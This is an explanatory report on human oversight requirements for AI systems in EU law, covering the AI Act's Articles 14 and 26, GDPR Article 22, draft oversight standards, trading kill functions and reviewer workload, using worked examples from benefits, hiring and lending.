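# Human oversight requirements for AI systems and what counts as an equivalent

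## What is human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system is the set of arrangements that let people supervise the system while it is in use and intervene effectively when it errs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. They measure its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a similar definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Both definitions require the ability to intervene as well as to monitor, so someone who can watch a dashboard but cannot change anything is not providing human oversight.

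### Five things a person may do

A public agency that pays housing benefit might use a software tool to flag claims that look fraudulent. The tool compares what claimants declare with tax and employment records, and a flag can lead to a suspended payment. People can take part in this process at five points, and a legal rule on "oversight" may concern any of them.

A decision gate requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. For example, a caseworker may have to approve each suspension of benefits, and the claimant keeps receiving money until she does. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, describes a rule under which the system may "build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone by itself. As written, the rule appears to require approval only for refusals.

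Alternatively, the tool suspends payments on its own while a supervisor monitors the flags and steps in when something looks wrong, such as when flags from one district triple overnight. She can step in only if she can see signs of a problem, and the EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer difficult cases to a person. A welfare tool may process a case with undocumented hardship, or with income records that conflict with the declared income, like any other case unless its designers built in a way to alert a person.

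An override changes a single result. The caseworker opens a flagged claim, finds that the tool counted a one-off redundancy payment as monthly salary, and replaces the flag with her own decision that the claim is sound. The tool keeps running and may make the same mistake with the next claimant. Staff also can't always use their formal authority to override. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the power to change the result. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of guidelines made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

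Review after a complaint comes later still. An official reconsiders the case only after the payment has stopped and the claimant has objected, and by then her rent may be overdue. Unlike the internal checks, though, this review lets the claimant tell the agency what its records do not show.

The last possibility is to stop the system. If the tool starts flagging everyone with a hyphenated surname, correcting cases one by one is impractical, so the agency needs a stop function, a control that halts the system and brings it to a safe state. Here that would presumably mean that payments continue while staff check claims by hand, since freezing every payment could do more damage than the fault. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes "stop-the-line" authority that operators can use without risk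 of reprisal.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and policy writers usually describe these roles with the metaphor of a loop. The Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2026) describes a person as "in the loop" when the software makes suggestions and the person validates or corrects them before anything happens. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people "on the loop" as acting mainly as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. Some writers add a more distant position, "over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

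Computer scientists use "in the loop" loosely, both for an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly asks for labels and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026) give these examples in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* and propose a causal test instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, modify or override them. This role is corrective, like a switch. In the benefits agency, no payments stop if the caseworker who must approve suspensions calls in sick, but if the supervisor who monitors an automatic process is absent, payments stop as usual and nobody checks.

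The test also catches a change that is easy to miss. One influential scale of automation places a computer that acts if the human approves just one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that this small step is a difference in kind. When an agency moves from "suspend when the caseworker confirms" to "suspend after 48 hours unless the caseworker objects", the system no longer needs the caseworker's approval to act, though her screen may look much the same.

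Corrective roles also differ in timing. A supervisor may be able to act before a particular suspension takes effect. An auditor reading last week's logs can change only how the tool treats later claimants. Someone else may set limits in advance, such as never suspending payments to a household with an infant, and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory, respectively. A role is synchronous if the reviewer can still prevent the outcome, even after a delay, as when the agency holds a day's flags overnight and releases them only after a batch review. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide roles by organisational layer. A radiologist corrects one report, a system designer watches for declining performance across many, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual obligations.

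Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight in the strict sense is always corrective, because an overseer stands outside the process she oversees. In their view, a clerk who clicks "approve" on every flag without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing. They are surely right about the clerk, but their general claim is harder to reconcile with legislation. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, requires two people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux do allow for this, since they accept that one person can be both in the loop and an overseer, and they say they are not explaining the Act's own terms. Still, being necessary for a decision is different from being able to correct it, and a rule may require either.

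### Two families of law

The EU AI Act places human oversight duties on both providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which are those in the categories subject to the Act's strictest product requirements. Providers are the organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. They must design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under *Recital 73* of the Act, the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before the system reaches the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, must then assign oversight to competent and trained staff with sufficient authority.

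These duties do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which gives the dates as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026. Annex III covers tools that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, so the agency's fraud tool would probably be high-risk from December 2027.

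The other family protects the person a decision is about. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts solely automated decisions. These are decisions about a person that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The article can apply however the software was built, even if it follows a set of fixed rules with no AI.

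A tool designed for human oversight can therefore still be used without it. A vendor may supply a tool with clear explanations, an override button and an off switch, while the agency lets every flag suspend a payment without human review. The vendor may have met its design duty, but the claimants still face solely automated decisions. If a caseworker instead studies every file before deciding, the decisions are no longer solely automated, but the vendor must still design the tool for oversight.

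The protection against automated decisions is by far the older of the two. The French law of January 1978 on computing, files and liberties (final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés*, 1977) set stricter limits for courts than for administrative and private decision-makers. A judge could not base a decision appraising human conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Such processing could not be the *sole* basis for administrative and private decisions. Article 3 also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

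The EU adopted the rule about a sole basis in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which covered decisions with legal or significant effects that rested solely on automated processing intended to evaluate things like creditworthiness or conduct. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) reports that hardly any other country had such a provision at the time. National legislators could implement it as a right that people had to invoke, as Norway did, or as a prohibition, as Belgium did. Bygrave likened the right to a house of cards because it collapsed if any one of its four conditions was not met. But he read "solely" broadly, so that a decision in an official's name still counted as solely automated if nobody had actively assessed the computer's result before it became final.

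Baum and Laux write that Article 22, on its wording, concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, whereas Article 14 concerns whether a human was effective. This contrast fits the wording but is too sharp as an account of what lawyers have taken the protection to require. The European Commission was already insisting in 1992 that "human judgement must have its place", and Bygrave looked for real human influence on the outcome.

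The design duty has a shorter history. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body to the Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines list "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements and name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to achieve oversight. They were not binding, but the AI Act later made oversight a legal requirement. Recital 27 of the Act, quoted in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, refers back to the group's work.

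### What oversight is for

To judge whether something can replace a human check, we need to know what the check was for. Lawmakers have given several reasons, the most familiar being to catch errors. Under Article 14, oversight aims to "prevent or minimise the risks" (quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reconstruct the reasoning behind such rules. Software is fast and consistent but brittle when a case differs even slightly from those its developers had in mind, while people are slow and inconsistent but can take in context. Regulators probably hope to combine the strengths of both, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that the result can as easily combine their weaknesses. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should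 prompt doubt.

When the Commission proposed the forerunner of Article 15 in 1990, it was concerned less with accuracy than with protecting people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. Institutions harm that interest when they base a decision only on a person's "data shadow". Bygrave also finds a concern for dignity here, and suggests that being judged by a machine can itself be an insult, at least when the person has no reason to expect it. Even a fraud detector that never made mistakes would still be open to that objection. Recital 27 of the AI Act also mentions human dignity and personal autonomy.

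A human decision-maker is supposed to answer for the outcome. In 1992 the Commission feared that a computer's result looks so objective that an official gives it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The sceptics' strongest argument concerns accountability. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes up Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shirk accountability for the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) fits his description. Its software compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy.

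Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision. Article 3 of the French law directly supported this ability. The 1995 directive's example of a suitable safeguard was an arrangement that lets the person express his point of view. Bygrave infers that those responsible must also hear that view before the decision is final and take it into account.

A replacement may serve one of these purposes and fail another. For example, the agency could replace the caseworker's approval with a second program that rechecks each flag. Even if tests showed that the program found more false flags than the caseworkers did, claimants would have nobody to talk to, and no official would answer for the result. An independent appeals office would let claimants contest decisions but would do little to prevent harm, because claimants reach it only after the money has stopped. Crootof and colleagues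 distinguish several roles for the human in the loop, including corrective, justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles. A claim that an arrangement is "as good as" human approval means little unless the person making it specifies the role.

### Equivalence and waiver

An equivalent mechanism is an arrangement that the law or a competent authority accepts in place of the prescribed one because it gives at least the same protection. A waiver is an authority's permission to omit a required measure, whether or not anything replaces it. If the benefits agency persuades its regulator that rechecking flags and delaying every suspension protects claimants as well as a caseworker's approval does, it has an equivalent. If the regulator lets it skip approval for six months because half the caseworkers have left, it has a waiver, even if it promises extra audits in the meantime. The agency had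 to show how well claimants would fare to obtain the equivalent, whereas the waiver required only a good enough reason for skipping approval.

Legislators sometimes write an exemption from human oversight into the same rule as a substitute for it. Article 15(2) of the 1995 directive allowed solely automated decisions in connection with a contract if suitable measures safeguarded the person's interests in place of human judgment. It also allowed them, with no substitute, if the person got what they had asked for. The Commission had used bank loans to explain the idea in 1992. A lender could approve a loan on a computer score alone, but after a negative score it had to protect the applicant, for example by deferring the answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Bygrave doubted that approval is always harmless. An automated assessment that misses some detail of an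 applicant's life may offer her a smaller loan on worse terms than she qualifies for, and she may see no problem with it.

The last sentence of *Article 14* contains a similar exemption. From 2 December 2027, two people must confirm a biometric match, but this requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under Union or national law. The rest of Article 14 still applies to those systems, but the authority using one does not have to show that another safeguard protects a misidentified traveller as well as the second person's check would.

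## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between the company that makes it and the organisation that uses it. For example, if a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose store managers, the software company is the provider, with duties under Article 14, and the supermarket chain is the deployer, with duties under Article 26. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, neither has to comply until 2 December 2027 for tools of this kind.

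### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14(1), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to design the system so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A second program that monitors a hiring tool's rankings may therefore help the overseers but can't be one of them. Tests before the sale don't count as this oversight because the tool isn't yet in use. The paragraph expressly includes human-machine interface tools, so the provider must also design the recruiter's screen to support effective oversight.

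Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. For example, a recruiter who interviews the ten highest-ranked candidates and never opens the other applications may be misusing a tool that comes with instructions to read them all, but any vendor could foresee this. Oversight matters most, under this paragraph, where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on training data and cybersecurity. The vendor must still meet those requirements, so it can't leave a known bias in the data and rely on recruiters to correct for it.

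Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A tool that sends rejection emails overnight presumably needs stronger measures than one that only sorts a list for a recruiter to read. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The vendor in our example might build in a display of the passages that raised or lowered a candidate's rank, and instruct employers to have someone read a random sample of low-ranked applications every week.

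Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". First, they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for anomalies. For example, the supermarket's recruiter should know if the tool handles foreign qualifications badly and be able to notice if nobody over fifty has reached a shortlist in the past month.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system, like the ranking tool, gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make. This duty covers only awareness. Article 14 sets no limit on how often recruiters may follow a bad ranking, and a vendor could arguably comply by providing a clear warning and some training material, even if recruiters kept deferring to the tool.

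The Act separately requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly. If a hiring tool scores a candidate 82 out of 100, the recruiter needs to know whether the score is a predicted chance of success in the job, a measure of how closely the candidate matches the advertisement, or a position relative to the other applicants.

She must then be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the tool, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For a vacancy that the tool suits badly, she could read every application by hand. She could also reverse a rejection the tool has already made.

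Finally, an overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. In a safe state, recruitment software might send no more rejections and hold applications in a queue. Article 14 does not specify the technical details, and a European standard on human oversight is still in draft.

Under paragraph 4, the recruiter must have the power to intervene, but nobody has to approve each ranking or even each rejection. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a corrective role. A tool that rejects candidates automatically while a competent supervisor monitors it could therefore satisfy Article 14, though perhaps not Article 22 of the GDPR.

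### Two people for one biometric match

Paragraph 5 does require human approval before a result takes effect, in the form of a two-person check on biometric matches. It applies to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, such as software that compares the faces in a camera feed with a watch list. Both people need the necessary competence, training and authority, and if either declines to confirm the match, it has no effect. They must verify the match "separately", so a supervisor who countersigns a colleague's conclusion without looking at the images presumably does not meet the requirement. The provider must plan for this check in its oversight measures, for example by having the software withhold an alert until two users have examined the match under their own logins.

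The exception for police, border and asylum work applies only if Union or national law provides for it, so a police force can't drop the double check merely because it finds the check slow. But if many member states pass such laws, the rule will have little effect on the bodies that probably have the most use for these systems.

Some protection would remain for people whom the police identify from recorded footage, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, law enforcement authorities may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on such a system's output. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours. They don't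 need it for an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. If the court or administrative authority refuses, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the supermarket chain must follow the vendor's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who understands the tool but needs a regional director's permission to depart from its ranking lacks authority. Another recruiter may have full authority but too little time to use it, with 400 applications to get through by Friday. The Polish employment advisers who seldom managed to use their formal power of override were in much the same position. Article 26 doesn't define support, but it presumably includes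 time.

Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources when they implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The chain can therefore choose which recruiter reads the weekly sample of low-ranked applications, and on which day. The wording doesn't clearly let it replace this review with another check, such as an automated fairness test, even if the test would find more errors. A deployer that prefers its own method would do better to ask the provider to change the instructions.

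The chain must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Suppose the recruiter notices that the tool repeatedly ranks women returning from maternity leave at the bottom of the list. Article 14 ensures that she can switch the tool off, and Article 26 would probably require the chain to do so. After a serious incident, the chain must also inform the vendor immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

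The Act treats a financial institution as having fulfilled the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. A bank that used the same ranking tool would therefore not have to show that those rules detect unfair rankings as well as monitoring under the vendor's instructions would. It would still have to assign competent people to oversight.

The chain has several other duties that support the overseer or the people the tool assesses. It must retain any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must inform workers' representatives and affected staff before it uses the tool in the workplace, and tell candidates that they are subject to it. A city council deploying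 the tool would also have to check the EU database of high-risk systems, and could not use the tool if the vendor had not registered it there.

### Why a recruiter's final say does not change the category

These requirements are expensive. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, reject the idea that a vendor can avoid them by writing in the manual that a recruiter makes every final decision. Under Article 6(2), classification depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, and human involvement can't change that purpose. Ranking job candidates therefore counts as recruitment even if a person makes the final hiring decision.

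Having human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Article 14 requires oversight for every high-risk system, so if oversight took a system out of the category, any provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer be subject to it.

The vendor can't avoid these duties through careful labelling either, because intended purpose depends on the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation together. The European Commission writes that a clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. An employer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose. If the supermarket chain took a general-purpose assistant that was not classified as high-risk and set it up to rank applicants, the chain could become the provider and have to meet Article 14.

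Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III. But the next paragraph of the draft allows the type and degree of human involvement to serve as evidence for an exemption under Article 6(3), which exists for systems that don't materially influence the outcome. Law firms' summaries of the draft differ, and each fits a different step. Arthur Cox, an Irish firm, reports that human involvement has "no effect" on classification, which is correct for the Annex III step. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, writes that employment tools may be high-risk where they materially influence decisions, even if a human makes the final one, which fits the Article 6(3) step.

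A provider can claim this exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions, which the Commission reads narrowly:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

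The ranking tool meets none of the conditions. Software that files applications by vacancy or marks exact duplicates may perform a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking involves a value judgment. Preparatory work may give the recruiter general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not an evaluation of a particular candidate. The second and third conditions require a person to have finished her work first, but the recruiter sees the ranking before she starts.

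A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. A tool that predicts how well each applicant would run a store almost certainly does this, even if recruiters check the result. The rule also applies when the people profiled are recruiters. One of the draft's examples is a system that looks for deviations from a company's earlier recruitment decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. It might meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption because it profiles the interviewers.

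Human review matters most under the third condition. Suppose the vendor instead sold a product that compares completed hiring assessments with earlier ones and flags inconsistencies without profiling anybody. The vendor could claim the exemption only if a flag leads to "proper" human review before it affects the assessment. According to the draft, this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must consider both the system's result and the material behind the original assessment. The system should also provide information about the discrepancy, because a reviewer can do little with a flag alone.

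A vendor might also try to split the ranking tool into modules that each look harmless, with one extracting work histories, another matching them to the advertisement and a third ordering the results. The Commission would assess the modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in the EU database. A national authority can ask for this documentation.

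These guidelines are still a draft and are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance software vendor Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026, a month longer than planned, and that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted that text or issued the further guidelines it has promised on the requirements themselves, which would cover Article 14. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced its own guide to Article 14.

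### When the duties apply

High-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, and those in products covered by Annex I a year later. The European Union postponed both dates, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

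| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product under Annex I, Section A, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system of either kind, with no significant design change after the relevant date | Not at all, unless intended for public authorities (then by 2 August 2030) |
| AI in machinery | Not directly; corresponding design rules are due under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

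The treatment of an older system depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the EU market, and the same date applies to later units of the same design. If the vendor launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it can keep selling the tool to new customers in 2029, and neither the vendor nor those customers will have duties under Articles 14 and 26. The amendment doesn't settle whether retraining the model on new data is a significant change in design, which could matter a lot. The benefits agency's fraud tool is treated differently because a public authority uses it. If the tool is already on the market, its vendor and the agency must comply by 2 August 2030.

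### What the amending regulation changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The supermarket chain can't rely on this change for its overseers, because Article 26 will still require them to have the necessary competence and training.

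A new Article 2(13) could reduce the provider's oversight duties for some products. It allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where EU product law listed in Section A of Annex I already gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission decides this for defined groups of systems, so a medical device manufacturer can't declare that its own safeguards are as good. The regulation sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission's decision, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028. The Commission can't use this power to limit the deployer's duties in Article 26.

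The regulation moved only one product group, machinery, out of the Act's direct application, by transferring it from Section A to Section B of Annex I. For example, Article 14 will not apply directly to an AI component that halts a robot arm when a worker's hand comes too close. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and give a consistent level of protection. These additions are to apply by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer will therefore probably still have to design the arm for human oversight, but under machinery law.

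The factory that uses the arm may be less affected. The regulation lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect, and the list omits Article 26. Unless machinery or workplace safety law imposes a similar duty, the factory will not have to assign a competent, trained person with authority to oversee the arm. It would still have to assign one for a high-risk tool that ranks applicants for jobs on the same production line.

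## What must review, override and stop functions be able to do?

Article 14 requires that people can override or stop a high-risk system, but it gives no figure for how quickly a stop must work or how many cases one reviewer can handle. Technical standards are supposed to supply this kind of detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting one on human oversight, called prEN 18229-3. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

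According to *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), the AI Act does not expressly define human oversight and spreads its elements across several provisions. The draft has a section of terms related to human oversight, which may fill this gap.

DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft, but its table of contents is free (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The headings show which subjects the draft covers but not what a provider must do about each one, so the examples below illustrate the headings' ordinary meaning.

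### Where the draft stands

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. The working group sent that version to the European Commission early in 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. By July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed human oversight separately as Part 3. Older guidance therefore cites the wrong part. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), the Spanish agency's advice until harmonised standards arrive, still refers to Part 1.

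BSI published the British edition of the new draft on 30 July 2026. The German edition followed on 7 August, and DIN took comments until 7 October. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in this public enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result as of early December. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes emergency measures from October 2025 that let CEN and CENELEC publish the standard without a second vote if the first is positive. The European Commission would then review the text and decide whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, and only a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity.

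The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). At the same pace, the oversight standard would reach the Official Journal around the end of June 2027. Vendors would then have little time to redesign anything, as the first high-risk duties apply about five months later, on 2 December.

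### Four ways to intervene

The draft lists four functions for the "designated person" who oversees a system: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. They correspond closely to the powers in Article 14. Suppose an online lender uses software that assesses creditworthiness and approves or refuses applications.

A loan officer disregards the software's score when she decides an application without it. If the score still sets the interest rate after she approves the loan on other grounds, it has influenced the outcome, so the vendor would also have to let her remove it from the later steps.

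A reviewer overrides a refusal by replacing it with an approval. Her decision must then reach the program that notifies the applicant, and it must remain in force even if the software recalculates every score overnight.

Reversal is harder because the refusal has already taken effect. The lender may have sent the letter and cut the customer's overdraft. The officer can restore the overdraft only if a record shows that the refusal triggered the cut. She can't get back the flat the customer lost while waiting for a mortgage, so a reversal function is a poor substitute for an earlier check when the harm is permanent.

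The last function is to bring the system to a safe state, and what counts as safe depends on the use. A robot arm holding a heavy load shouldn't drop it when someone presses stop, and software that sorts emergency calls can't leave callers waiting until an engineer arrives.

### Before, during or after the decision

The functions are useful only if someone knows when to use them. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. An officer at the lender might read a sample of last week's refusals, respond when the software reports conflicting income records, or watch the refusal rate on a dashboard all day.

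All three sound corrective in Baum and Laux's terms, because the software can produce a decision without anyone's approval. The headings include a decision gate only for remote biometric identification, where one clause concerns "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and another the independence of reviewers. Article 14 likewise applies its two-person check only to that case. The lender may still choose a gate, and the full text may well treat a gate as a form of alert-triggered intervention.

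Under *Statement 37*, part of the Australian government's guidance for agencies that use AI, an agency should define which information is critical enough for a real-time alert, the levels of severity, the threshold or unusual behaviour that triggers each level, and who receives the alert and how. For example, the lender might text its head of lending if refusals in one region double within an hour, but put a single application with conflicting records in an ordinary work queue.

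The draft also has a clause on the "reaction timeframe". The arithmetic behind such a timeframe is simple, whatever the clause requires. A person can prevent harm only if

time to raise the alert + time in the queue + time to review + time to act < time until the harm occurs.

If these steps take 1, 20, 3 and 1 minutes, the lender needs 25 minutes. That is fast enough to stop a letter that goes out the next morning, but far too slow for a credit decision at a shop's checkout. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. At the checkout, she can do so only if the software holds the decision until she responds.

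Sometimes a system can't wait for a person to intervene, and the draft has a clause headed "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". This may become the draft's most important clause for anyone who wants to replace a person with something else. The heading is compatible with a rule that requires automatic limits in place of the person, or one that merely requires the provider to document why nobody can intervene in time.

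### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators already regulate machines that act faster than people. Under Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since 3 January 2018, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality", meaning it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program and leave the others running.

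Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must monitor the firm's algorithmic trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the relevant event. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

Even five seconds is a long time in trading, so the regulation also requires firms to set automatic limits, such as on the price and size of orders. Firms must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. Once it reaches that limit, the system shuts itself off until a designated member of staff decides it is safe to restart and turns it back on.

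The kill functionality cancels unfilled orders, but it doesn't undo completed trades or sell shares that a faulty algorithm has already bought. In the draft standard's terms, it is a stop without a reversal, and a firm may need to take further steps to reach a safe state.

A firm can have warnings and staff on hand and still fail to stop a faulty system in time, as a US case from before these rules shows. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When staff intervened, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the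 seven servers where it was working correctly.

### Taking over from the machine

Knight's staff could intervene but misunderstood the state of the system. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), addresses this kind of problem. It covers how observable a system's state is, how the system moves from one state to another, the process and cost of transferring control, the reaction to uncertainty during a transfer, and how to verify and validate all this.

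Taking over from software takes time and effort, though people often talk about it as if it were instantaneous. If the lender's officer stops the software at noon, she needs to know which of the morning's decisions have gone out and which are still in the outgoing queue. Until she finds out, neither she nor the software is really in control, and an applicant could receive two contradictory letters.

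ISO and the IEC, the international bodies that produced that specification, are also preparing ISO/IEC 42105, which extends it from controllability to human control and monitoring more generally. The draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers every type of organisation and the whole life cycle of a system, so both the lender and its vendor could use it. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and Portail Qualité still listed the document as under development in July 2026.

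ISO/IEC 42105 will offer guidance and set no fixed requirements, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that auditors certify against. The European draft contains requirements and an annex that matches its clauses to the AI Act. According to the European Commission, Europe prefers to adopt international standards but writes its own where they don't align with the Act. A vendor that followed only ISO/IEC 42105 would therefore still have to show separately that its product meets Article 14.

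### How many reviewers does it take?

The draft has a clause on "overload and conflict". To illustrate overload with hypothetical figures, suppose the lender's software makes 1,200 decisions an hour and a person needs three minutes to review one. Reviewing every decision would take 3,600 minutes of work each hour, or 60 reviewers working without breaks. If the software flags 5% of decisions for review, or 60 an hour, three reviewers are enough.

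Now suppose that 2% of the decisions are wrong, which is 24 an hour. If the flags catch 70% of these errors and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see, reviewers see about 17 errors and correct about 10. Of the roughly 14 errors that remain, about half were never flagged, and reviewers saw the rest but let them through.

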